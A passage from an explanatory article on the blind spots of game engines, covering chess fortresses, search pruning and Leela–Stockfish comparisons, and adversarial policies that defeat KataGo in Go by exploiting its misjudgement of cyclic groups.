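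If an engine reduces unlikely moves less, it has less time for the likely ones. Crystal, a version of Stockfish built for solving problems, prunes and reduces less aggressively. Zahavy and colleagues gave it two minutes per move on 200 puzzles that enthusiasts had collected because engines found them hard. Crystal solved 81.5% and Stockfish 15 solved 79.6%. On another set of 560 puzzles, Stockfish solved 99.0% and Crystal solved 98.4%. Crystal also contains special code for fortresses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

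### Plaskett's Puzzle

The test of Plaskett's Puzzle by Maharaj and colleagues shows how a real search distributed its visits. White wins the corrected version with a knight check and, two moves later, a bishop check that gives up the knight. Judged by material, the sacrifice looks unjustified until the line ends in checkmate.

Leela's network gave the first knight check a prior of 7.4%, so the search soon visited it. But after 60 million nodes, the move had received only 0.36% of the search, or about 216,000 nodes. Another knight move, which captured a pawn and had a higher prior of 15.75%, had received 92.4%, even though Leela gave it only a 3% chance of winning, less than any other move in its top five. Leela's network also predicts how long the game will last, and Maharaj and colleagues think this drew the search towards the move that would delay defeat longest.

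When Leela started from the position after the knight check, it needed 5.5 million nodes, 25 times as many as the move had received in the full search. If the move's share of visits had stayed the same, the full search would have needed about 1.5 billion nodes to give it that many.

Stockfish 14 found the mate after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions. Maharaj and colleagues suspect that late move reductions delayed it, because the bishop check leaves White with less material than the alternatives and so probably came late in the move order. They calculated that Leela had received 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, after adjusting for the two programs' speeds in a 2021 engine championship. The test covers one puzzle and versions of both programs that are now several years old, so it is weak evidence about which type of search handles such positions better today.

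### Training on the positions that search avoids

Self-play can leave the same gaps as search, because a program that never plays a move gets no training results from the positions after it. Zahavy and colleagues tested this with a small set of multi-step chess puzzles chosen to defeat engines. AlphaZero solved 12% with a million visits per position. A version trained by starting half its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without being given the solutions, solved 76%. Starting some games from later points in the solutions raised this to 88%, and choosing early moves more randomly raised it to 94%. The program was tested on the same puzzles it had trained on, so these gains show that it could learn the answers once it reached the positions, but not whether it would solve new puzzles.

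*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a way to find such positions automatically. On its own turns in the tree, the program uses PUCT as usual. On the opponent's turns, it uses PUCT only for a set number of visits, which can be as low as five. It then freezes each reply's share of those visits and picks later replies at random in the same proportions. If a five-visit search misses the opponent's best reply, the program continues to evaluate its own moves as if the opponent will usually miss it.

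Joshi's example is a balanced position from a self-play game. Ordinary PUCT selects a quiet rook move, while search-contempt selects a pawn push because the resulting position looks slightly better for White at five visits. The network scores that position at 0.004, almost exactly even, but Joshi puts its true score at −0.82, close to a certain loss for White. On the next move, the network's own score drops to about −0.34. Ordinary search keeps the misjudged position out of the training games by avoiding the pawn push. When search-contempt plays the push, the network can then learn from the game's result that the position is bad.

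The method also helps a program that starts without its queen and relies on its opponent's mistakes to win. The table shows how often the program won from that start against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes per move | Ordinary PUCT | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Ordinary PUCT did worse at 20,000 nodes than at 800. According to Joshi, this is because a longer search assumes stronger replies and so rejects tricks that work against a weaker opponent. Underestimating the opponent is a handicap in an even game, but Joshi accepts some weaker play in exchange for more varied training games.

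Joshi suggests that these games could fill gaps in the training data and make programs harder to exploit, but had not yet trained a network on them. The experiments measure only playing strength and the kinds of games produced.

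## Chess fortresses

A fortress is a chess position in which one side has more material but can't break through the other side's defence, so the game is a draw if the defender plays correctly. Zahavy and colleagues included the following example in a set of test positions for engines. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's. K is a king, B a bishop and P a pawn.

```
8  . . . . . k . .
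7  . . . . . B p .
6  . . . . . p P .
5  . K . . p P . .
4  . . . . P . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White is a bishop ahead. The pawns stand head to head in three pairs. None of them can move, because a pawn moves straight forward unless it captures diagonally, and these have nothing to capture. A bishop moves diagonally, so it stays on squares of one colour. White's bishop is on a light square and Black's pawns are all on dark squares, so the bishop can never attack them.

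White's king can walk up to the pawns, but a king may not capture a protected piece. The pawn on f6 protects the one on e5, the pawn on g7 protects the one on f6, and Black's king protects the pawn on g7. Black only has to keep moving the king back and forth near the g7 pawn. If White takes away the king's last free square without attacking the king, Black has no legal move, and the game is also a draw, by stalemate.

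Zahavy and colleagues made two more versions of this position, one with four White bishops and one with nine, all on light squares. With the piece values given earlier, White leads by 3.2 pawns in the original, 12.8 with four bishops and 28.8 with nine. All three positions are draws because light-squared bishops cannot attack pawns on dark squares.

A bishop is worth about three pawns on average because in most positions it can attack something. A piece count gives it the same value even when it can't. A neural network could learn to distinguish these cases, but few of its training positions are locked, and in ordinary positions an extra bishop usually wins.

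### How the draw rules enter the search

A game in which neither side makes progress can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if each player makes fifty moves in a row without a pawn move or a capture. To apply the fifty-move rule, programs count the plies since the last pawn move or capture and declare a draw at 100.

As the induction argument showed, only a draw under one of these rules can correct the score while the stronger side has safe quiet moves. Repetition seldom produces that draw, because a line that repeats a position scores 0 and a line that reaches a new one scores +3, so minimax picks the new line. If White's king has 30 squares to choose from and the bishop 25, they can form 750 arrangements, and White needs only about 50 of them before the fifty-move rule applies.

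A search from the start of the count must therefore look 100 plies ahead. Stockfish's developers reported that an earlier version searched an average of 1.5 moves per ply, and at that rate a tree 100 plies deep has about 4 × 10¹⁷ final positions. According to the Stockfish project, version 18 searches over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At that speed, searching the tree would take more than 25 years. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because different move orders often lead to the same position and an engine can reuse its earlier result.

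Each ply without a pawn move or capture brings the fifty-move draw closer. After 80 such plies, the draw is only 20 plies away, well within reach of the search. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes this pattern in a locked position where White has extra pieces. Stockfish scores the position as a White win until the draw is close enough for the search to find.

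The engine can then postpone the draw again. Suppose White's score is +3.0 and the count is at 96. Every quiet move leads to a draw within four plies and scores 0. A pawn move that loses the pawn scores +2.0 and resets the count to zero, so White plays it, and the draw is again 100 plies away. If a position allows k such moves or captures, the players can postpone the draw for up to about 100 × (k + 1) plies, which is 300 moves by each side when k = 5.

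This is the horizon effect again, but with a draw instead of a lost piece. It can't happen in the position at the start of this section because White has no pawn moves or captures.

Postponing the draw can also lose the game. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes a three-minute game from 2008 between the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and Rybka, then the top engine. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns had locked the board, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was ahead in material but could not break through. As a draw under the fifty-move rule approached, Rybka opened the position with a pawn move, the only way to avoid the draw. Nakamura won in 271 moves.

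Rybka was very short of time, so its evaluator wasn't the only cause. But the game shows how finding the draw can make an engine play worse. Until its search reaches the draw, the engine has no reason to force the play. Once it does, the engine compares the draw's correct score of 0 with a much too high score for another move, and chooses the other move.

### Two games between Stockfish and Leela

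In game 189 of the 23rd Computer Chess Championship's rapid event, Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report that Stockfish scored one position from this game at +7 after searching 11 billion nodes. Stockfish's score stayed above +3, which they equate with a winning chance of more than 99%, for over 100 moves. Pawn moves or captures kept restarting the fifty-move count, which delayed the draw.

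Monroe and Chalmers gave the same position to CF-240M, a network with 243 million parameters that they had trained on Leela's self-play games. Without search, it estimated that Leela's side had a 2.2% chance of winning, a 76.3% chance of drawing and a 21.5% chance of losing. That is about −0.19 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1. The network also assigned a prior of 92.8% to the only drawing move, a king move.

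CF-240M is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It treats the 64 squares as separate inputs, and in each layer it learns how much weight to give every other square when processing each one. AlphaZero's convolutional network combined neighbouring squares in each layer, so information took several layers to cross the board. Whether a fortress holds depends on the whole board, which may be why a transformer evaluates it more accurately, although Monroe and Chalmers did not test that explanation.

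In another Leela–Stockfish game, Leela advanced a pawn to trap a White rook. CF-240M gave the pawn move a prior of 37% and Black a 40.3% chance of winning. Removing the White pawn that made the trap possible from the position lowered the prior to 4.8% and Black's winning chance to 17.1%, even though it gave Black a pawn's worth of material. The network's evaluation evidently depended on the rook's freedom to move as well as the piece count. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions in that game, but its score turned negative only several moves after the rook was trapped.

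The other fortress arose on 8 April 2025. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a position that Stockfish, playing White, scored as practically a certain win. White had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Black's king, and was about to win another pawn. On move 47 Leela gave up its queen, and White's queen and rooks then had no way into Black's position. Stockfish moved them about for more than thirty moves, then gave up a rook on moves 83 and 84 and pushed a pawn twice. These captures and pawn moves restarted the fifty-move count, but the fortress held.

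Each program had half an hour plus five seconds per move, and the game was drawn after 264 plies, according to the game record Uski posted in *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*. Leela used both its search and its network, so the game doesn't show which of them found the queen sacrifice. Stockfish won the match, as McShane notes, so its weakness in this position did not make it the weaker program overall.

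### Detecting a fortress from scores that stop rising

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) proposed a way to recognise a fortress without correcting the evaluator. In a won position, deeper search usually finds progress, such as a captured pawn or a better-placed king, and the score rises. In a fortress, no progress is possible, so the score may be very high but stays almost the same from some depth onward, and several moves tend to share it.

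In a test on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual by the trainer Mark Dvoretsky, two leading programs of the time, Rybka and Houdini, searched each position to every depth from 2 to 20 plies. Both programs' scores levelled off in all 12, apart from slight oscillations in Houdini's. In another fortress from the manual, Rybka's scores for its five best moves were practically identical from nine plies on.

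The method could also warn an engine before it enters a fortress. In a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai, Hazai was losing and offered a queen for a knight. Petrosian, playing White, took it, Hazai locked the board with pawns, and the game was drawn. Guid and Bratko found that every leading program of 2012 would also have taken the queen. White had a slower plan that won, so this blind spot would turn a win into a draw. In the locked position, Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in White's favour at all depths from 2 to 20. An engine that checked for flat scores could have looked for another move.

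But a flat score doesn't prove that a position is drawn. In another of Dvoretsky's positions, the scores of White's best-scoring moves levelled off in the same way, but White can win by sacrificing two of the last three pawns. In its normal mode, Rybka did not choose the first sacrifice even at 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko had it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice ranked first at 17 plies. Before that, its score was below the others but had been rising since the shallowest searches. They suggest that when the best moves' scores level off, the engine should examine all the other moves and search further on any whose score keeps rising. In this position, scoring every move to 12 plies took less than ten seconds.

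Guid and Bratko also found flat scores in one of the easiest wins in chess, king and rook against king. An older version of Rybka gave every winning position in that endgame the same score, 4.92, whenever it searched four plies or more, unless the search found checkmate. Because the scores didn't distinguish good moves from pointless ones, Rybka sometimes moved aimlessly. In 100 games from positions where White could force mate in 16 moves, a ten-ply search failed to win 19 within the fifty-move limit. A two-ply search, whose scores did vary, won every game from randomly chosen positions.

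With that version of Rybka, the method would have mistaken a completely won endgame for a fortress. The 12-position experiment measures how often the method recognises real fortresses, but not how often it makes this mistake, and Guid and Bratko call for a larger test. The result is still useful to an analyst who has time to search at several depths. A score of +6.8 looks like a win, but there is reason to doubt it if the score stays the same at every depth.

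### The Penrose positions

The physicist Roger Penrose composed a position that is a standard example of this blind spot. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, a lead of nearly 30 pawns by the usual piece values. But Black's queen, rooks and king are packed behind interlocked pawns and can't move. The three bishops are all on dark squares, so White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another, where they can't attack it. White can capture either rook with a pawn, but that opens the pawn wall and loses.

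Datta reports in *CHESS#1244* that engines score this drawn position as lost for White but still choose the moves that draw. They probably find these moves because a search soon reveals what happens when Black's pieces get out.

Zahavy and colleagues tried variations of the position on a web version of Stockfish that was not running at full strength. Stockfish correctly scored the position as a draw when Black had only one bishop, but not when Black had a second, equally useless one. When they gave White enough extra bishops to lead in material, Stockfish wrongly scored White as winning. Both errors favored the side with more material.

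They then built a test set of 53 positions from two Penrose compositions, variations on them, other locked positions and known fortresses. A program passed a position if its value after searching was close enough to the true result. The table gives the share of positions each program passed after a shorter and a longer search. The shorter search was two minutes for Stockfish and Crystal (the Stockfish variant with fortress code) and one million visits for AlphaZero. The longer search was 20 minutes for Stockfish and Crystal and 100 million visits for AlphaZero.

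| Program | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |

AlphaZero solved about two more of the 53 positions with a hundred times as many visits. Stockfish 15 solved between seven and eight more with ten times as much time, so extra search can help here. Crystal scored almost as well after two minutes as Stockfish 15 did after 20, which suggests that Crystal's special code saved a lot of searching.

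Of the 53 positions, 46 are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would pass 87% of them, far more than any of these engines. The other seven are wins or losses, often made by adding or removing a single piece, and they help distinguish an engine that recognises fortresses from one that calls everything a draw.

A version of AlphaZero that Zahavy and colleagues trained with less compute passed only 3.64% with a million visits. They inspected its values in two positions where White can draw. In both, the network alone predicted a White win. The positions were probably too unlike anything in the training games; counting pieces can't explain the error, because White was far behind in material. Search corrected the value to a draw in one position, but in the original Penrose position it changed the prediction to a White loss, which was also wrong.

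### Learning from games that start in a fortress

Self-play from the test puzzles, described earlier, raised the lower-compute version's pass rate from 3.64% to 96.23%. Its network then scored both inspected positions correctly without any search. Self-play provided the drawn result that search had lacked, because a self-play game continues until the draw happens and the network then learns from it.

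AlphaZero passed all 53 positions, including the remaining two, when Zahavy and colleagues also varied the fifty-move count. They started some games with the count already at 20, 40, 60 or 80, so a draw could come after as few as 20 plies. AlphaZero's network receives the count as an input, so it could learn how the count affects the result.

These figures come from the positions AlphaZero trained on. To test whether the training generalized, Zahavy and colleagues trained another version on 36 randomly chosen positions and tested it on the other 17, of which it passed 15. But the two groups contained variations of the same compositions, so a test position could differ from a training position by one piece. When they excluded the original Penrose position and all its variations from training, AlphaZero passed only two of 17.

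Fifteen of those 17 are draws, so a program that had learned to always answer "draw" would have done much better. AlphaZero had instead learned about particular pawn structures. Training removed the blind spot for those structures and similar ones, but left most of it in place for a fortress of a different shape.

### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to cover AlphaZero's blind spots with a team of players. A single network served as up to ten players, with an extra input indicating which player was moving. Together, the players trained for about as many games as a single AlphaZero. To make them differ, the training rewarded each player for reaching positions that its most similar teammate rarely reached.

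For each player i, let ψᵢ be a list of how often each piece stands on each square, averaged over that player's games. Let j be the teammate with the most similar list and d the distance between the two lists. For a position with piece placement φ, the extra reward is

(1 − (d/ℓ)³) φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ),

where ℓ is the desired distance. If the players are too similar, the first factor is positive and the reward favours placements typical of i and unusual for j. If they are too far apart, the factor turns negative and pulls them together. At distance ℓ the reward disappears, and the player can concentrate on winning. One member, player 0, trained only to win.

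Each player searched the position separately, and a rule then selected one player's answer. Zahavy and colleagues usually took the players whose values were within a small margin of the highest, then chose the one with the lowest value. This guards against trusting the most overoptimistic player. They also counted how often at least one player was right, which is the best that any selection rule could do.

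| Penrose set | 1 million visits | 100 million visits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Player 0 | 40.9% | 50.3% |
| Player chosen by the rule | 41.5% | 49.7% |
| At least one player right | 43.4% | 54.7% |

With the longer search, player 0 beat AlphaZero by five percentage points, but choosing among the players didn't improve on that. Even perfect selection would have raised the total only from AlphaZero's 24 positions to 29, while using ten searches instead of one.

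The team helped much more on the 200 hard puzzles from chess enthusiasts described earlier. At 100 million visits, AlphaZero solved 66.0% of them and the team's chosen player solved 77.6%. Many of those puzzles require an unusual move, which one player may examine when another doesn't. In a fortress, several moves may hold the draw, and the difficulty is evaluating the position correctly. Players who prefer different openings and pawn structures can still all lack experience of locked positions, and then they make the same errors.

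### Whether Leela recognises fortresses better than Stockfish

Monroe and Chalmers argue that their networks detect fortresses that the best conventional engines miss, and the two games above support this claim. But they chose their examples to illustrate the point, and they report no success rate over a set of fortresses. CF-240M also still gave Leela's side a 21.5% chance of losing a drawn position.

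Other sources are less favourable to Leela. The essay on Stockfish's limits claims that Leela does no better on such positions, but it names no version and gives no results. Zahavy and colleagues summarise a more careful 2021 study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on fortresses and on versions of them with pieces added or removed. Even the best network failed on some of these positions after a million visits. Often the search had explored the correct move too little, and considering several of Leela's top moves gave better results. In other positions Leela chose the right move but misjudged the position's value.

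These findings can all be true because they describe different networks. Steingrimsson's study is older than CF-240M, whose training games date from 2023 and 2024. In the Penrose results, AlphaZero passed fewer positions than Stockfish 15, so guiding MCTS with a large network does not guarantee an advantage. If Leela now has an edge, the most likely reason is its newer networks.

Those networks have since improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that adjusts how strongly squares influence each other according to the position. The paper gives the example of locked pawns, which reduce the influence between distant squares by blocking the lines between them. Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger with this network than with a convolutional network of about the same size. Leela versions with such networks beat Stockfish in the final of one knockout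 tournament and won two other large events. These results measure overall strength, and fortresses are too rare to account for much of it.

That rarity also affects Stockfish's development. One reader points out in a reply to the essay that every change to Stockfish must pass testing in large numbers of self-play games. Code that recognises fortresses may slow the engine slightly in every game and help in very few, so it has historically not been worth adding.

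Even so, according to its release notes, Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions" because of improvements to the search, including correction history, which adjusts the evaluator's scores using what the search has found. The notes give no figures for fortresses, and the notes for version 19 don't mention fortresses. But Stockfish 19 was trained on a Leela network's scores and may have picked up how that network scores fortresses, so comparisons between older versions of Stockfish and Leela are a poor guide to how they differ today.

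## Why Go programs misjudge cyclic groups

In a chess fortress, the evaluator can stay wrong until the draw rules end the game. In Go, the error about a cyclic group ends when the group is captured, and a long enough search can reach that capture. Until the search gets that far, the evaluator wrongly scores the group as safe in nearly every frontier position that still contains it.

### How KataGo loses a cyclic group

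In this diagram, X marks the stones of the victim, the program under attack, and O marks the adversary's.

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The 14 X stones form a closed loop around five O stones, and more O stones surround the loop. The loop's only liberty is the empty point in the middle, which is also the only liberty of the five inner stones. If O plays there first, it captures all 14 X stones. If X plays there first, it captures the five inner stones, which leaves room for two separate empty points that make the loop permanently safe.

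Loops in real games are less regular and take much longer to build. Wang and colleagues describe a typical loss by KataGo, which played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group that any strong player would have judged dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined up into a loop. From move 74 the adversary surrounded the loop in turn, over more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with one simple move and won by a huge margin, but after that no defence worked.

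Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving move. The usual defence is to capture the inner group before the opponent captures the loop. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is easy because the inner group has few liberties and cannot be defended.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, and in some games it swings wildly before that. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

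KataGo may survive without its network detecting the danger. A Go expert on the team examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one KataGo had formed a loop or was one stone short of it. In four games the adversary could have captured the loop at once or on its next turn, but did not. In the other six KataGo escaped by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the loop to another group. Most of these were moves that a player with a large lead would make anyway to finish the game.

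### How a weak player found the error

Wang and colleagues discovered this weakness when their adversary exploited it. They froze the strongest KataGo network at the time, from 2022, and trained a much smaller network only to beat it. The adversary started with random weights, played repeatedly against KataGo, and learned only from its own moves.

On KataGo's turns in the search tree, the adversary drew a move at random from KataGo's policy prior instead of assuming that KataGo would find the best reply. A trap that a good player would avoid could therefore score well if KataGo's network gave the losing moves a high probability.

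The adversary first trained against an early version of KataGo without search, because it would have learned little from losing every game to a much stronger opponent. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger opponent, up to the 2022 network with 131,072 visits per move. An earlier adversary had learned to trick KataGo into passing too soon, so Wang and colleagues blocked such passes before training this one.

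After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not loops. By about 270 million steps, it was winning mainly by capturing loops. The whole run took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which reduces the share to about 10%.

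The adversary plays Go badly, so its wins suggest a particular error in its opponent rather than greater skill. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on the Go server KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much.

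Strange play alone is not enough to beat KataGo either. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played at random, filled the edge of the board, spiralled inwards or mirrored KataGo's moves. With early passes blocked, KataGo beat them almost every time, even without search. David Wu, KataGo's creator, says in Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

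### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu thinks the error arises because each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggests the network learns to pass a running count of liberties along the group. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the count from one side and passes the total to the other.

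Counting this way works on a line of stones, or on a group that branches like a tree, because the count starts at one end and stops at another. On a loop, the count returns to where it began and adds the same liberties again. The table shows the highest count for a line and a loop, each with 14 stones and four liberties in total, if the count moves one stone per layer.

| Layers | Line | Loop |
|---|---|---|
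| 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 28 | 4 | 8 |
| 42 | 4 | 12 |

The KataGo network in these experiments had 40 blocks of layers, enough to pass a liberty count around this loop at least twice. The network would then count a group's four liberties as eight or more and score the group as very safe.

To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, and Wu argues that training does little to reward this. Small loops, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common in games, and a few layers can recognise them. Large loops that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, and the simple count is right in all the other games.

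Wu's main evidence is that the misjudgement consistently disappeared when Wu edited positions to break the loop but keep the inner group surrounded. One commenter objected that KataGo can solve other problems in which a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, since those problems contain no large loop. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution combined with scarce data is the main reason for the error.

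KataGo's network also receives liberty counts from hand-written code, which complicates Wu's explanation. The explanation holds only if the network relies on a count of its own as well.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the loop but barely affected the score, the safety of any group or the best move. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

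To locate the difference, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In layer 26, these numbers form 256 channels, each a grid covering the whole board. Two or three channels differed strongly across the whole grid, and there was nothing comparable in earlier layers. The same channels stood out in all three pairs of positions, although less clearly in the one pair where the loop really was safe. As a check, they changed a stone in a loop that was already broken, and those channels no longer stood out.

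The same channels differed between the original network and a later one that Wu had begun to train on cyclic positions. These results suggest the channels respond to whether a loop is closed. It also makes sense that the difference appears late, because a count must travel all the way around a loop before it can go wrong.

But the channels may only be passing on an error that begins earlier, because the retrained network already differed clearly from the older ones at around layer 21. Wang and colleagues suggest altering the channels directly as a next step. Without such a test, there is no proof that the channels cause the misjudgement, or that the network is miscounting liberties.

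### Testing a network without convolutions

If convolution is the cause, a network that doesn't rely on it should not make the error. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer. Like the chess transformers described earlier, it connects distant parts of the board within a single layer. They kept KataGo's input features and output layers and trained the new network only on games it played against itself.

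At 65,536 visits per move, the transformer played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals. At the same setting, it lost 78% of its games to a version of the adversary that Tseng and colleagues had trained further against it. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it plays at novice level and should never win such a game.

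The transformer had 16 layers, which might be too few to analyse a large loop. To check, Tseng and colleagues built a cyclic position with a smaller loop on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but after 512 visits the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the figure fell to 1.7%. On this small board, increasing the search to 2,048 visits corrected the program's evaluation of the original position.

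Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, although they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or another design might avoid it. Convolution may still make the weakness worse, since a convolutional network they trained in the same way became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than their transformer did.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found a larger effect. They trained two ten-block networks, one purely convolutional and one with three transformer blocks. On 24 games from the original attack, the probability of a successful attack was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. Transformer blocks evidently help a network recognise loops, but they do not remove the error.

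### Whether self-play is to blame

With convolution apparently ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. In self-play, a program's opponent always evaluates positions exactly as it does. If the network scores a loop as safe, neither side has much reason to surround it, so few games end in the capture that would correct the score. Chess programs have the same problem with moves they never try and so never learn to evaluate.

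Self-play cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks of Ju and colleagues also misjudged loops, and they learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Large loops under attack are rare in both human games and self-play. According to Wu, a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Wu's changes to KataGo's training also suggest that scarce data is a cause. Wu started a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from cyclic positions. Two months later, the network's predictions had changed greatly in many such positions, although some types were harder to learn.

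Separately trained networks all overrate loops, probably because they share a shortcut that works only on ordinary groups. Scarce data alone doesn't explain the shared mistake, since a network trained without examples of loops could just as easily underrate them. In convolutional networks, the shortcut could plausibly be Wu's repeated count, but nobody has shown what the equivalent would be in a transformer.

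### The same error in other Go programs

Wang and colleagues also tried their adversary, without further training, on Leela Zero, a Go program separate from the chess program Leela, and on ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero. The adversary captured loops to win 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, with both programs at settings that should make them stronger than any human.

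These rates are low partly because the adversary still predicted its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, so they probably understate how widely programs share the error. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another AlphaZero-style program, MiniGo, on individual positions, and all three badly misjudged cyclic groups. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the research, adds the Chinese program Fine Art to the list.

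A person can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. In the KataGo game, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat the vision transformer at 65,536 visits. The attack therefore depends on a general strategy that a person can learn, rather than an exact arrangement of stones that only a computer could find.

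### Other weaknesses of Go programs

Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, list several older weaknesses. The best known is the ladder, one of the first tactics beginners learn. The attacker puts a group in atari, the defender extends it by one stone, and the attacker puts it in atari again, so the stones zigzag across the board. The defender saves the group if it reaches a friendly stone and loses it if it reaches the edge or an enemy stone. Each player has only one sensible move per turn, but the outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away.

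Programs sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids the problem because hand-written code works out the ladders and gives the results to the network. In tests by Ju and colleagues, transformer blocks raised the share of ladders that a network recognised correctly from 59.15% to 80.01%.

Programs have also failed to detect that a very large group was one or two moves from capture, in positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. Hand-written code supplies KataGo with liberty counts, which reduce this problem but evidently don't prevent it from losing cyclic groups.

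The Flying Dagger is an opening sequence so complicated that a player who doesn't know certain unusual moves falls behind. Wu added many of its variations to KataGo's training to address this. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions when they trained their transformer, and its one loss to a professional began with a mistake in the Flying Dagger. The same professional agreed to avoid the sequence in the next game, and the transformer won.

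Each of these remedies required someone to know about the weakness first. Cyclic groups were harder to deal with because the attack works against heavy search, usually decides the game and doesn't depend on a memorised sequence.

Another weakness appears only on a board that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by joining them all, which surrounds a large White group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black can connect them, and otherwise Black can connect any other two. But when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suspect this happens because Black must answer every threat correctly over a long series of moves, and a single missed reply lets White permanently separate the columns.

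## How many visits KataGo needs to see the danger

A few dozen visits per move correct some of KataGo's errors, but others remain at a billion. Wang and colleagues measured both kinds on the strongest KataGo network of 2022. Their figures are out of date because Wu has since retrained KataGo on cyclic positions. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. The 2022 network is still worth studying because nobody had trained it on the positions that defeat it, so the experiments show what search can do without that training.

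### An error that 32 visits repair

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, without capturing any large groups. The adversary took a small corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo and scattered weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

Human players would agree that the weak stones were dead and remove them before counting, but the computer rules that KataGo trained under score the board as it stands. *Adversarial policies in Go*, FAR AI's website for the project, explains that the adversary gets points for its corner, but KataGo gets none for the area where the adversary still has stones.

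Without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games to this adversary. In another 250 games, it passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move before passing, its network predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, even though a single pass would make it lose by an average of 86.

The adversary's win rate fell to 15.3% when KataGo used eight visits per move. When Wang and colleagues had the adversary simulate KataGo's search instead of predicting its moves from the policy prior alone, the adversary won 87.8% of games at eight visits but only 8% at 16. At 32 visits, the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo with either method.

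So few visits are probably enough because the loss is only two plies away. If KataGo passes and the opponent passes, the game ends, so the first visit to follow those two passes adds a true loss to the average value of passing.

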